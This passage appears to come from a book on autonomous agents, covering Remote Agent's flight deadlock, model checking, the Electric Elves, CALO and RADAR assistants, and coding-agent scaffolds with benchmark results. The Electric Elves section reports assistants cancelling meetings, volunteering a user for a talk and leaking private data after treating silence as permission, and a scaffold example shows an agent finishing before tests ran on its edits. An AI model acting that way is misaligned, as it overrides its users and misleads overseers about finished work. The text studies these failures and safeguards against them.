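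At about 7 a.m. on Tuesday, the team noticed that the agent had not turned the ion engine off as planned. The spacecraft was in no danger, but the Executive had stopped carrying out the plan. Its low-level commands still worked, so the engineers used them to gather information and then ended the run. They estimated that it had met 70 per cent of the test objectives.

The engineers had prepared for much worse failures by making it possible to disable the whole experiment with a single command, sent either from the ground or by the spacecraft's ordinary fault-protection software. A small separate program controlled all messages to and from Remote Agent and could shut it down without its cooperation. This property also matters for the stop commands of current agents. The engineers also set Remote Agent to react to faults slightly earlier than the ordinary software. If it failed to fix a fault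 quickly enough, the ordinary software would terminate it and take over.

By late Tuesday afternoon the team had found the bug and written a correction. JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) credits the agent with providing all the clues. Bernard and colleagues give more of the credit to the engineers, who worked from data the spacecraft sent back.

The team decided not to install the correction because nobody had tested it enough. Project managers also thought the bug was very unlikely to recur during a shorter run. This estimate relied on the same ground tests that had not revealed the bug, but the team prepared a procedure in case it recurred. Within about ten hours, the team designed and tested a new six-hour scenario covering the remaining objectives.

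The second run took place on Friday 21 May. The agent handled three more simulated faults: an electronics unit that stopped communicating, a faulty sensor and a stuck thruster. But a message about the engine was lost before it reached Remote Agent, so the agent's estimate of the engine's state no longer matched the actual state. The mismatch was harmless. The team had known that lost messages could cause such a mismatch and that resending the readings at intervals would prevent it, but had considered that change outside the experiment's scope.

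Between them, the two runs met all of the objectives. This is good evidence that planning, execution and diagnosis could work together on a real spacecraft. It is weaker evidence that the agent was reliable, because it ran for only about 35 hours, controlled only some of the spacecraft's systems and faced faults that its engineers had chosen.

### How the Executive froze

The deadlock involved two of the Executive's threads, which woke each other by sending signals. To avoid missing a signal while it was busy, the first thread checked a counter that went up whenever a signal arrived. If the counter had changed since its last check, the thread had work to do; otherwise, it slept until the next signal.

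Suppose the counter is at 4. The first thread reads it, finds no change and prepares to sleep. Before it does, the computer switches to the second thread, which sends a signal. The signal raises the counter to 5 but wakes no thread, because none is asleep yet. The second thread then waits for a reply. The first thread resumes and goes to sleep without rechecking the counter, so the two threads wait for each other indefinitely.

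The remedy was to put checking the counter and going to sleep in a critical section, a single step that no other thread could interrupt. A time limit on the wait would also have helped, because the first thread would have woken, read 5 from the counter and carried on.

Both in-flight failures were missed updates. Hearsay-II's modules usually ran again after a change, but in Remote Agent one missed signal was enough to stop the plan.

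### Why thousands of tests missed it

The team had run the software about 3,000 times on Earth without seeing the bug. If the flight had been another run under the same conditions, 3,000 clean runs would have put the chance of failure below about 1 in 1,000, with 95 per cent confidence. Different conditions in flight are a more likely explanation than chance. The order in which threads run depends on small details of the machine and on whatever else it is doing. Most of the formal tests used simplified simulators, and only about 30 used the ground systems that included the real flight software.

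The planner's tests assumed that the spacecraft would take at most 20 minutes to turn, but some turns took over an hour. The test generator also varied conditions in pairs, but at least one failure depended on three conditions together: the time the engine needed to start, the time until the next photographs and the length of a turn. The team discovered many such problems only in the last four months.

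Engineers could not test all 172,800 moments at which the agent might have to replan, one for each second of the two days, so they identified 25 times at which the structure of the plan would change and ran 88 tests around them. The tests exposed two new bugs and showed that the planner would fail at about 0.5 per cent of possible starting times. The method worked because the engineers understood the planner's model well enough to predict when its behaviour would change.

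Connections between parts caused much of the trouble during development. Of the 580 reported problems, 100 concerned the Executive, and most of those involved connecting it to the planner and Livingstone. Late corrections were also risky because each required a new round of tests. A review board rejected 18 of 66 requested changes, including 6 of the last 10.

### Model checking before and after the flight

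A model checker is a program that explores every state a system can reach. An engineer writes a simplified version of the system and a rule it should obey, such as "a task releases all its locks before it ends". From the starting state, the checker tries every possible next step, then every step after that, and records the states it has visited. If it finds a state that breaks the rule, it prints the sequence of steps that led there.

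Model checking suits programs with several threads because a model checker controls the order in which the threads' steps run and can try every order. Two threads that each take ten steps can interleave in 184,756 orders. A test follows one of them, and the tester usually cannot choose which. Pecheur points out in *Verification and Validation of Autonomy Software at NASA* that a program that passes a test may still fail the next time it runs with the same inputs.

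*Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* describes how Havelund, Lowry and colleagues used this method in 1997 to examine the core services that stopped tasks in the Executive from interfering with one another. A task that needed the camera on locked that condition in a table, while a separate database recorded the spacecraft's actual state. A watcher thread compared the two whenever either changed, and raised an alarm if a locked condition no longer held.

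The researchers spent about 12 person-weeks reducing about 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model. Checking the model took another week, with individual runs lasting no more than about 20 seconds. They found five errors, all of which they describe in the paper's abstract as concurrency errors (faults in how simultaneous tasks interact). In the detailed account, however, they classify only four that way and describe the fifth as a minor inefficiency in which some code ran twice.

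One of the four had the same form as the later flight bug. A condition could break after the watcher had checked its counters but before it went to sleep. The watcher would then miss the change, and tasks would keep relying on a condition that no longer held. The researchers recommended a critical section, which the flight bug later needed too.

The developers had known about this kind of error for two years when it occurred in flight, but the flight bug was in a different part of the Executive, which programmers wrote after the 1997 study had ended. The study was meant to evaluate model checking, and its team had neither the assignment nor the resources to check everything.

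After the failure, Havelund and colleagues tested whether their methods could have caught it. They received the source code on a Friday without being told where the error was. One group read the code and marked about 700 suspicious lines. A second group turned these into a small model, and by Sunday morning the checker had found the deadlock. But they had heard that the problem involved an exchange between a planner process and an Executive process, and members of both groups recognized the pattern from 1997. The exercise shows that a checker can quickly confirm a suspicion, but it is weaker evidence of how easily one could find an unfamiliar error in the whole program.

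The method has limits even for conventional software. The number of states grows exponentially with the size of the system, so engineers have to simplify the model, and they may leave out the error. In 1997 the researchers had no proof that their simplified model preserved every fault. Their success depended on being able to describe exactly the relevant locks, counters and signals, and the steps that changed them. They did not check whether a plan was wise or a diagnosis correct.

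### Checking an agent that contains a language model

Nobody can explore every state of a large language model in this way, because it has far too many possible inputs and there is no short description of how it turns them into replies. But a checker may not need to predict the replies. The 1997 model allowed conditions on the spacecraft to break at awkward moments and tested whether the Executive would detect this. A scaffold's designer could similarly treat the language model as a part that may request any permitted action at any time, and check whether a rule holds for every possible request.

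A coding agent's scaffold might let it finish only after the tests have passed. The agent starts the tests in the background and edits the program while they run. The tests pass on the old version, and the scaffold records "passed". When the agent then tries to finish, the scaffold lets it, although the tests haven't run on the new version. A model checker could find this sequence without information about why the language model made the edit.

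The scaffold can prevent this by storing the version number with each test result and comparing that number with the current version when the agent asks to finish. It must compare the versions and accept the work in a single uninterrupted step. Otherwise another edit could arrive between the two, as the signal did in Remote Agent.

Some recent designs make checks like this easier. For example, the skill system GraSP already verifies each compiled plan before running it. The version comparison is the kind of independent control that de Macedo requires.

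A proof about the scaffold is of little use if the agent can bypass the scaffold. An agent with unrestricted command-line access can change a file without using the scaffold's editing tool, so the version number may not change. Narrower tools let the designer prove more, but they also restrict what the agent can do. For the many coding tasks that need the command line, the designer may have to settle for checking the files themselves just before accepting the work.

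The rule also has to use a condition the scaffold can represent. "These tests passed on this version" is precise enough, unlike "these tests cover the problem the user cares about". When Remote Agent's planner scheduled the camera to stay on, the Executive could translate that into a definite state to maintain. If one language model sends another a note that the login code "should be fine now", the scaffold can check that the note arrived, but not whether both models interpret it the same way or whether it is true.

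Pecheur also noted that when a system changes while it runs, an analysis made beforehand may no longer apply. He suggested checking the affected parts before each change takes effect, though this might leave very little time and memory for the check. An agent that saves new skills raises the same problem. Its scaffold could easily check which tools a new skill is allowed to call. Checking that the skill works as described would be much harder, and many skills have no exact specification to check against.

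## Office assistants before language models

Engineers watched Remote Agent closely while it was in control, but an office assistant gets much less attention. Its user is busy and often away from the screen, and colleagues decide whether to attend meetings based on what it tells them. Between 2000 and 2009, three American projects built assistants for this setting: Electric Elves, CALO and RADAR. DARPA, which had also funded Hearsay-II and Harpy, paid for all three. Electric Elves had real users and some memorable accidents, while RADAR had the best experiments.

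### Electric Elves

Electric Elves ran day and night from June to December 2000 in a research group at the University of Southern California. Chalupsky, Gil and colleagues describe it in *Electric Elves* as a system of about 15 agents, nine of which were personal assistants. (In a later account, the number of assistants is almost a dozen.) The researchers named each assistant Friday, after Robinson Crusoe's servant.

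Friday tracked its user through a calendar, infrared signals inside the building, activity on the user's computer and, outdoors, a GPS receiver attached to a handheld device. If the user seemed likely to miss a meeting, Friday sent a message asking whether to cancel it, delay it or let it go ahead without them. The agents also held a weekly auction to find a speaker for the research meeting, tracked visitors' flights and faxed lunch orders to nearby restaurants.

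The agents coordinated through STEAM, a teamwork model that Milind Tambe had developed for simulated helicopter pilots. His 1997 paper *Towards Flexible Teamwork* explains why the pilots needed it. In one run, a scout helicopter crashed into a hillside, and the rest of its company waited indefinitely for its report. Under STEAM, agents jointly commit to a goal. An agent that discovers the goal is impossible, irrelevant or already met has to tell the others before it drops out, and the team can give a missing member's job to someone else. In Electric Elves, a software layer called Teamcore handled this coordination for every agent. If a speaker failed to appear, for example, Teamcore arranged a substitute.

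According to the Information Sciences Institute, where the group worked, Electric Elves combined the institute's existing agent projects. The parts were written in Python, Soar, C++, Lisp and a language that was translated into Java, and they ran on several operating systems. A shared messaging system, the CoABS Grid, connected many of the parts and carried more than 40,000 messages. Deciding when an agent should act on a message turned out to be harder than delivering it.

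### When Friday acted alone

Friday saved its user some time whenever it made a decision alone, but it might also order an expensive dinner for someone who wasn't hungry. It therefore needed adjustable autonomy, the ability to act alone in some cases and ask its user in others. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) explains how the first version learned this from examples. In each case, Friday asked its user what to do and whether it could make such decisions itself in future. The program C4.5 turned the answers into a decision tree, a series of tests on the situation that ends in a choice.

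This worked until a user failed to answer. Friday would then wait indefinitely, much like the helicopters, and keep everyone in the meeting room waiting too. The researchers added a five-minute limit, after which Friday acted on what it had learned.

Some results were embarrassing. Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director because the decision tree learned by C4.5 had generalized too far from its training examples. If a user has let Friday cancel three meetings with students, and the tree has never had to distinguish a student from a director, it may treat them alike.

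David Pynadath's Friday wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting because he had not replied and the time limit forced it to choose. Another Friday delayed a single meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. It was applying its learned rule correctly, but the rule didn't account for the nuisance to the other attendees. Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation he was unwilling to give. It had learned a wrong rule from a few examples. It asked him first, but when he didn't answer within the time limit, it acted on the rule.

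The time limit kept Friday from waiting forever, but it also made Friday treat silence as permission. A user who wants Friday to ask about a decision has already indicated that Friday shouldn't make it alone, and five minutes without a reply don't change that. A time limit would have helped Remote Agent's sleeping thread, which could have woken up and found the signal it had missed, but Friday had no new information when its five minutes ran out.

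The agents also leaked private information, and in a 2008 retrospective Tambe and colleagues count privacy among the project's main lessons. The leaks stemmed from the design, because Friday had to collect its user's location and schedule to do its job and share some of this to coordinate with other people. Friday learned when to delay a meeting, but this learning did not cover which information to withhold. Even an accurate notice that someone is running late can reveal more than that person would have chosen to tell.

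### Costs and constraints

The researchers replaced the decision tree with a Markov decision process (MDP), a model for making a series of choices under uncertainty. An MDP specifies the states an agent may be in, the actions it can take, what they cost and how likely each action is to lead to each new state. The lowest expected cost from state *s* is

*V*(*s*) = min over *a* of [*C*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) *V*(*s′*)],

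where *C* is the immediate cost of action *a*, *P* is the probability of moving to state *s′*, and the sum covers all the possible next states. The agent therefore weighs what may happen later as well as what an action costs now.

Suppose a meeting is about to start and the user has not replied. There is a 30 per cent chance that they still want the meeting, and wrongly cancelling it would cost 100, so the expected cost of cancelling is 30. A 15-minute delay would cost 10 in other people's time, with an 80 per cent chance of resolving the matter at no further cost. If it doesn't, assume that cancelling still has an expected cost of 30. The delay then has an expected cost of

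10 + 0.2 × 30 = 16,

and Friday should delay. If a second delay would cost 40 because the others are losing patience, Friday should not delay again. A model with such costs would not produce 50 delays in a row.

Chalupsky and colleagues give an example of an actual policy. If the user has not arrived five minutes before a meeting, Friday asks what to do. At the starting time it keeps waiting, and five minutes later it delays the meeting by 15 minutes on its own authority. Friday can therefore take a decision back from a user who doesn't answer, but it uses that power to postpone the meeting, not cancel it. The researchers applied MDPs to rescheduling meetings and choosing speakers, but Friday still had no autonomy over ordering meals or accepting invitations.

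An MDP can still produce bad decisions if its costs or probabilities are wrong. In *Revisiting Asimov's First Law* (2001), Pynadath and Tambe added constraints that the agent could not override, even when its calculations favoured doing so. A user could forbid or require a particular action or state, for example by forbidding Friday to cancel a meeting with the director. Pynadath and Tambe proved that their algorithm produces policies that obey these constraints. But somebody has to think of each constraint in advance, and Friday has to recognize when it applies. Friday can't follow a ban on cancelling the director's meetings if the calendar entry is labelled only "budget".

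The evidence that the revised system helped is mostly informal. Chalupsky and colleagues cite the volume of coordination messages and how few emails group members had to send one another. The users worked in the division that built the system, and there was no comparison group.

Its successor, Travel Elves, monitored people's trips and had to serve users outside the laboratory. The researchers eventually deployed it at DARPA, where "things did not go exactly as planned" (Knoblock, Ambite and colleagues, 2008, *Beyond the elves*). Because of this experience, they returned to research on making the agents more intelligent.

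Electric Elves had already shown how fragile such a service could be. Its agents got flight and restaurant data from websites, and a small change in a page's layout could break the program that extracted the data. To repair such breaks, the system learned what the data usually looked like, such as that a street address tends to start with a number and a capitalized word. If the extracted text stopped fitting the pattern, the system searched the new page for text that did and learned new extraction rules from it. Flight times are harder to recover because yesterday's values will not be on today's page. A traveller who receives no warning can't easily tell whether the flight is on time or the agent has stopped working.

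### How CALO joined its parts

SRI, the institute that had built Shakey, began CALO (Cognitive Assistant that Learns and Organizes) in 2003 as part of a DARPA programme called Personalized Assistant that Learns (PAL). PAL also included Carnegie Mellon's RADAR. SRI's *Artificial intelligence* describes PAL as a five-year, $150 million programme with more than 300 researchers from 22 institutions. SRI's *75 Years of Innovation* gives the same numbers of researchers and institutions for CALO itself, so it is unclear how much of the money went to CALO.

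CALO was meant to organize a user's information, manage tasks, schedule meetings, prepare documents and follow discussions. Its components exchanged messages without waiting for replies. They shared an ontology, a formal description of the kinds of things in an office and how they relate. If the email component detected that a sponsor was coming on Wednesday, the calendar could treat the visit as an event with a time and participants, and the task manager could look up how to prepare for it.

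CALO's task manager had a library of procedures for jobs such as arranging a visit or claiming expenses. It carried out a procedure itself or passed parts to other components or the user. A separate monitor estimated the probability that each task would succeed and warned the task manager if that probability fell too low. In one of the designers' scenarios, the assistant asks the company to pay a conference fee. When the payment has not arrived and the deadline is close, the assistant suggests using the user's credit card instead. In 2007 CALO could change a real calendar and send real email, but it could only simulate purchases.

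Users decided which tasks to hand over and could restrict how CALO did them, for example by requiring it to ask before booking a meeting after five o'clock. Like the Elves, CALO had to handle people not answering. Its team-coordination component, a descendant of STEAM, could ask people whether they would finish a task on time and give the task to someone else if they said no or did not answer soon enough. The component used an extended MDP that accounts for the agent's uncertainty about how much progress the person has made.

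### Tests of learning

DARPA wanted yearly evidence that the assistants were learning. The tests focused on "learning in the wild", meaning knowledge that a system acquires through ordinary use. *The RADAR Test Methodology* (Steinfeld, Bennett and colleagues, 2006) gives the example of a room's capacity. It counts as learning in the wild if the assistant works out that it needs the capacity of one room and asks the user, but not if someone copies the whole building's specifications into the assistant beforehand. Evaluators can isolate this kind of learning by comparing an assistant that has been in use for a period with a copy that has only what its programmers gave it.

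CALO's experiments measured improvement from learning in a controlled setting meant to resemble real use. *Evaluating a Knowledge-Based Scheduling Assistant* (Yorke-Smith, 2018) reviews how this worked for PTIME, CALO's calendar component. A user could type "next tues afternoon with nigel and kim", and PTIME would typically offer about ten possible schedules. It then updated its model of the user's preferences based on their choice.

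With enough examples, PTIME could learn an accurate model. But in informal studies, users had little patience for the bad suggestions it made at first, so the team let them state their preferences at the start. A test that scored only the learned model could have missed this problem.

Yorke-Smith suggests that CALO's evaluation paid too little attention to whether the technology was useful and easy to use. The team had not realized at the start how robust the system would have to be for a proper evaluation. Testing in a real office takes considerably more development work, but Yorke-Smith considers it necessary when a laboratory cannot reproduce what affects users' behaviour. He also warns that a test of the whole system can mislead evaluators about one component, and that a test of one component can mislead them about the whole system. His retrospective offers lessons but no scores, and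 RADAR provides better evidence on whether learning helped people get work done.

### RADAR's user study

RADAR read a user's email, identified the tasks in it and helped with them. For example, if someone asked the user to put a new phone number on a website, RADAR could find the right form, fill it in and leave the user to check and submit it. It also had a program for optimizing schedules.

Steinfeld, Bennett and colleagues, in *Evaluation of an Integrated Multi-Task Machine Learning System*, report a study of 95 people who each took over the planning of a fictional conference. The four-day conference had more than 130 talks and posters and had just lost most of its rooms for a day and a half. The inbox contained 107 messages, 42 of them irrelevant. Participants had two hours to repair the schedule, update the website and write a briefing for the conference chair. Outside evaluators designed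 the crisis and the scoring, which ran from 0 to 1 and gave the schedule two-thirds of the weight.

The 29 people who used ordinary office software averaged 0.452. The 34 who used RADAR without learning averaged 0.492, and the 32 who used RADAR with learning averaged 0.605. Learning therefore accounted for 0.113 of the total gain of 0.153, or about 74 per cent.

The effect of learning is the more reliable result. The researchers tested both versions of RADAR in spring 2006 but had tested ordinary software the previous autumn, so the people in that group may have been different. Under an earlier scoring formula, the averages were 0.507 for ordinary software, 0.534 for RADAR without learning and 0.633 for RADAR with learning. The small difference between the first two was not statistically significant under that formula, but the advantage from learning was significant under both formulas.

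People did not like this version of RADAR much. On a seven-point scale where lower is better, they rated ordinary software 3.6 for ease of use and both versions of RADAR 4.6. But Freed, Carbonell and colleagues report in *RADAR* (2008) that later users felt more confident and found the tasks easier than people using ordinary software did.

Freed and colleagues also added a group who used ordinary software with a human assistant's help. *The Design and Evaluation of User Interfaces* (Faulring, Mohnkern and colleagues, 2009) reports a further test from August 2008. The table gives average scores, with the number of participants in brackets.

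| Test | Ordinary software | With a human assistant | RADAR without learning | RADAR with learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2 (Freed and colleagues) | 0.402 (18) | – | 0.509 (18) | 0.630 (18) |
| Year 3 (Freed and colleagues) | 0.409 (31) | 0.525 (20) | 0.534 (42) | 0.705 (32) |
| August 2008 (Faulring and colleagues) | – | – | 0.550 (23) | 0.754 (28) |

Learning helped in every test, and its contribution grew by 41 per cent between the second and third years. But it accounted for only 53 per cent of the gain over ordinary software in the second year and 58 per cent in the third, so the earlier figure of 74 per cent is not a stable estimate.

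The comparison with human assistants overstates RADAR's ability because the assistants had no schedule optimizer. They were members of the research team who shared the work and reminded participants about urgent tasks. Even without learning, RADAR did about as well as they did. Every test also used the same kind of conference crisis. The outside evaluators wrote new emails each time, so RADAR's builders could not prepare for particular messages, but they knew what types of task to expect. The results are good evidence that RADAR helped novices with this job, but they only weakly support conclusions about office work in general.

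### Measuring the parts inside the whole

It was harder to determine which parts of RADAR were responsible. In the first study, 56 per cent of participants using the version without learning wrote the briefing, which counted towards the score, compared with 28 per cent of those using the version with learning. Steinfeld and colleagues attribute this mainly to how people chose to spend their time. Someone who has a tool for updating the whole website at once may decide to work on the website, so a component can affect the score for an unrelated task.

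Testing every combination of the five components that learned from use in that version of RADAR would have been impractical. Each could be on or off, which makes 32 versions, and with 30 people for each, the study would have needed 960 participants. Removing one component at a time would have taken only about 150 more people than testing the full system, but it would have missed cases in which two components were useful only together. Researchers evaluating coding agents face a similar choice when they try to separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's.

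The August 2008 test came closest to isolating one group of components. By then RADAR had an adviser that learned from watching experts plan conferences. It suggested an order for the tasks and pointed out which to skip. For instance, it advised users to enter all room changes before running the schedule optimizer, since each run took time and cost money. With every other learning component switched on, adding the adviser raised the average score from 0.706 to 0.754. It also cut the standard deviation by 44 per cent, mostly because it helped the people who would otherwise have done worst.

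RADAR's email classifier had the opposite problem, in that it looked worse alone than in use. It found only 47 of the 102 task labels in a set of 123 emails and added 6 false ones. The designers had tuned it to avoid false alarms, which might have confused beginners. RADAR listed the remaining emails separately, and users could add the missing tasks themselves. Faulring and colleagues found that people using the full system scored 37 per cent higher than those using a version without learning, despite the classifier's omissions.

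RADAR could prepare work freely, but it generally needed the user's approval before doing anything that other people or systems would see. This rule would have stopped each of Friday's bad decisions about meetings and presentations, since all of them affected other people. It suited RADAR because its users were at their desks, but Friday's users were often stuck elsewhere, so the rule would have made Friday go back to waiting for them. Many language-model agents now have similar approval rules.

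### What survived

Siri is CALO's best-known descendant. SRI made it an independent company in 2007, Apple bought it in 2010, and it appeared on the iPhone 4S in 2011. SRI also lists the news service Trapit, the calendar Tempo AI and the travel guide Desti among the products from CALO's research. The US Army used technology from PAL in its command-post software. *Emma* (Berry, Donneau-Golencer and colleagues, 2008) describes another calendar assistant, which was in use at SRI that year.

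The US Navy took RADAR's message-classification technology beyond conference planning by adding it to the maintenance system for F/A-18 aircraft. On more than 6,500 trouble reports, the classifier had an F1 score of 0.84 for identifying the type of task and 0.72 for assigning a priority. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one number, and a perfect score is 1.

SRI's list is part of a celebration of its own history and gives little evidence of how well CALO worked as an assistant, but it does suggest which parts people wanted. Siri took spoken requests and answered questions or called on particular services. It did not manage a user's projects or negotiate with colleagues' assistants. The other products were even narrower. In everyday use, the separate parts did better than the integrated assistant, although RADAR's experiments found benefits from combining them.

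Those benefits depended on extensive preparation. RADAR's email classifier could recognize eight types of task, and its builders had connected it to forms and tools that suited the conference. Another office would have needed different ones. A calendar or classifier alone is easier to move to another office, and its users can more easily tell whether it works. Language models have since made part of the preparation much easier, because they can interpret an unfamiliar request without separate training for that type of task.

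*Calendar.help* describes a later Microsoft service with a narrow task, arranging meetings by email. The service divided common requests into small steps, automated the ones it could and gave the rest to human workers. If a request was too unusual for its standard procedures, a trained assistant took over the whole job. Unlike Friday, the service could pass difficult cases to people who were paid to handle them. With their help, it scheduled thousands of real meetings in a year.

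## Coding agents and what the scaffold adds

A coding agent uses one language model for everything, whereas CALO and RADAR needed a separate component for each kind of office task. The scaffold gives the model files and tools and sets its limits. Programmers adopted these agents quickly. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 456,000 code changes proposed by five leading agents in six months. The scaffold's contribution is harder to establish. On standard repair tasks, swapping one well-made scaffold for another usually changes the score by a few points at most, but a scaffold that doesn't suit its model or task can halve it.

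### From AutoGPT to current harnesses

AutoGPT, which the developer Toran Bruce Richards released in March 2023, ran GPT-4 in a loop to work toward a goal with little supervision. Its prompt specified a fixed reply format with the model's thoughts, a plan, a criticism of the plan and one command. A program extracted the command, ran it and called the model again. GPT-4 was a chat model, so the prompt had to include both instructions to plan and a format for using tools. AutoGPT attracted enormous interest but often repeated itself or strayed from the task.

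SWE-agent, built at Princeton University in 2024, had the narrower job of repairing software. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) credits it with introducing the agent-computer interface, a set of commands designed for a language model instead of a person. Its file viewer displayed 100 lines at a time, and its editor rejected changes that contained syntax errors. With GPT-4 Turbo, it solved 12.5 per cent of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real GitHub problems that grades each repair by running the project's tests.

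The same project later produced mini-SWE-agent, which dropped nearly all of this and gave the model a single tool for running shell commands. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) reports that mini-SWE-agent with Claude Opus 5.5 solved 93.1 per cent of 391 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of the benchmark. The two sets of tasks differ, but SWE-agent's special interface can't explain the gain, because mini-SWE-agent doesn't have it.

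Commercial harnesses grew in the meantime. Claude Code's system prompt and tool definitions take up 16,600 tokens (a token is roughly three-quarters of a word), compared with 7,000 for the open-source harness OpenCode and 800 for mini-SWE-agent. Ben Sghaier and colleagues found that five popular harnesses averaged between 1.5 and 18 releases a week.

### Inside Claude Code

Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code to move the sales-tax rates in a billing program into a settings file and to leave the customer database alone. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* explains that the model receives this request along with the system prompt, the tool definitions and CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for the project. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the scaffold also loads up to 200 lines of notes the agent saved in earlier sessions.

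The scaffold resends all of this with every model call, plus everything that has happened since. If the fixed part is 16,600 tokens and each step adds 2,000, a 50-step job sends about 3.3 million tokens and a 100-step job about 11.6 million. Providers charge less for text that exactly repeats the beginning of an earlier call, so designers avoid changing anything already sent. For example, when the working folder changes, OpenAI's Codex adds a message with the new folder and leaves the old message in place, so the model has to infer which is current (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*).

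To find the tax rates, the model can search file names with a tool called Glob, search file contents with Grep, and open files with Read. It changes files with Edit and runs the tests through Bash, which accepts shell commands. Claude Code can run several reading tools at once, but it runs edits and commands one at a time so that they don't conflict.

*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the editing rules of a similar harness built for the study's experiments. The model has to quote the exact text it is replacing. The harness rejects the edit if the agent hasn't read the file in that session, and it compares a fingerprint of the file's contents to detect changes made by someone else. This comparison guards against the same kind of error that Fikes worried about with Shakey, which could act on an outdated record of a door.

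Claude Code checks the programmer's permission settings before it edits a file or runs a command. In manual mode, it asks the programmer to approve each edit and most shell commands. In auto mode, the default in recent versions, a classifier reviews most actions and blocks those it rates as risky. Claude Code also saves a copy of each file before editing it so the programmer can undo the change, but it cannot undo changes to a remote database.

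When the context window is nearly full, Claude Code compacts the conversation by replacing the older part with a summary. Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. The programmer's request to leave the database alone could disappear this way halfway through the job. If the programmer had put it in CLAUDE.md, the scaffold would have sent it with every call, though the model could still have ignored it. A permission rule that blocks database commands would work even if the model never saw the request or ignored it, provided the agent had no other route to the database.

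Codex used to ask the model for a summary in ordinary words. According to Bolin, it now calls a dedicated OpenAI service that returns a shorter record, part of which is encrypted. This is more efficient, but a programmer can no longer read everything the agent carries forward.

The model can also hand a search to a sub-agent, which normally starts with an empty conversation and returns only its final report. This saves space in the main agent's context but hides what the sub-agent looked at or missed.

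The loop ends when the model replies without calling a tool. The programmer can also limit the number of turns or the spending, but neither limit applies by default. Limits are useful because failing runs tend to last longest. In the releases that Ben Sghaier and colleagues tested, unsolved tasks used 2.7 times as many tokens as solved ones. Claude Code labels a normal ending "success", which means only that the loop finished without an error, not that the tax rates are right. To check the rates, the programmer can add a hook, which is ordinary code that runs when the agent finishes.

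### The same model in different scaffolds

Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. They also repeated runs without changing anything, because an agent often solves a task once and fails it the next time. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved by the four models that ran on the larger of their two task sets, which held 445 tasks from SWE-bench Verified (391 for Claude Opus 5.5). Where there are two figures, the second is from a repeated run.

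| Harness | Claude Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 95.1 | 82.7, 84.0 | 78.2 | 69.7 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 93.1 | 82.7, 80.9 | 79.3 | 71.5, 70.3 |
| OpenCode | 93.4 | 82.9, 84.3 | 70.1 | 66.6 |

Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differ by 0.2 points, with a 90 per cent interval from −0.9 to 1.2. These two send the most and the least fixed text, so about 16,000 extra tokens of instructions and tool definitions made no measurable difference to the average. The result for Claude Opus 5.5 is less informative than the others because the model solved nearly everything, so a better harness could improve it only slightly.

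The other set consisted of the 45 hardest tasks. On these, repeating a run changed the outcome of a median of 13 per cent of tasks, and so did switching the harness. Switching the model changed the outcome of 26 per cent.

Thirteen per cent of 45 tasks is about six, so small comparisons are nearly worthless. If two equally good harnesses disagree on six tasks, the chance that one of them wins all six is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3 per cent. The chance that one wins at least five is 22 per cent. Only winning all six, a difference of 13 percentage points, would therefore be significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Many published claims about harnesses rest on smaller differences from a single run.

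Liu and Han did find some real effects of the harness. OpenCode trailed by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B, apparently in part because of how it handled long replies. When a reply hit the length limit, Claude Code asked the model to continue, but OpenCode did not. Thirty-four OpenCode runs ended at the limit, and 33 of them failed. With a higher limit, successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts at the affected tasks, though the increase could be chance (*p* = 0.076). With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hardest tasks, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points. A programmer who picked a harness based on one model's results could easily pick the wrong one for another model.

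Costs varied more than scores. With GLM-5.3-Flash, each solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 in OpenCode, though the number solved didn't differ detectably. With Claude Opus 5.5, the average attempt cost 42 cents in Claude Code and 39 in each of the other two scaffolds. The scaffold with the shortest prompt, mini-SWE-agent, wasn't always the cheapest. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it took 141 steps, compared with 104 for Claude Code, and used the most tokens of the three.

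Other experiments also found little difference between production harnesses. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three models with three scaffolds on 642 tasks. Differences between tasks explained 32 per cent of the variation in outcomes, the choice of model 2.7 per cent and the choice of scaffold 0.3 per cent. The model's share would have been larger if the three models had differed more in ability.

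METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared Claude Code and Codex with METR's own scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a plain loop, while Triframe has the model propose and rate several actions, then runs only the best. METR recalculated the time horizons on many random resamples of its data. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code gave a longer time horizon than ReAct in 50.7 per cent of the resamples, almost an even split. With GPT-5, Codex gave a longer one than Triframe in 14.5 per cent.

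The test was somewhat unfair to the products, which are designed for use with a person present. At the end of many runs, GPT-5 in Codex offered to do more work, although there was no user. Quadrupling the token budget barely changed Claude Code's preliminary result. Both models are now several generations old.

Ben Sghaier and colleagues ran 35 releases of the Qwen Code harness with the same model on 50 tasks, twice each. The average release solved 30.5 per cent, with no significant trend across releases. Average token use rose from about 391,000 per task in the first nine releases to nearly 668,000 in the latest. One update increased token use by 52 per cent without increasing the number of tasks solved. That update passed all of the project's automated tests, which checked whether the code ran, not how the agent behaved.

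Changing the model while keeping the scaffold fixed gives much larger differences. In mini-SWE-agent, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved 15 of the 45 hardest tasks in one run and 13 in another, while Claude Opus 5.5 solved 37. Liu and Han also cite *Agents' Last Exam*, in which scores varied by 4.9 points across five harnesses with the model fixed, and by 16.8 points across twelve models with the harness fixed. These ranges depend on which models and harnesses the researchers include, so no single ratio measures the importance of either.

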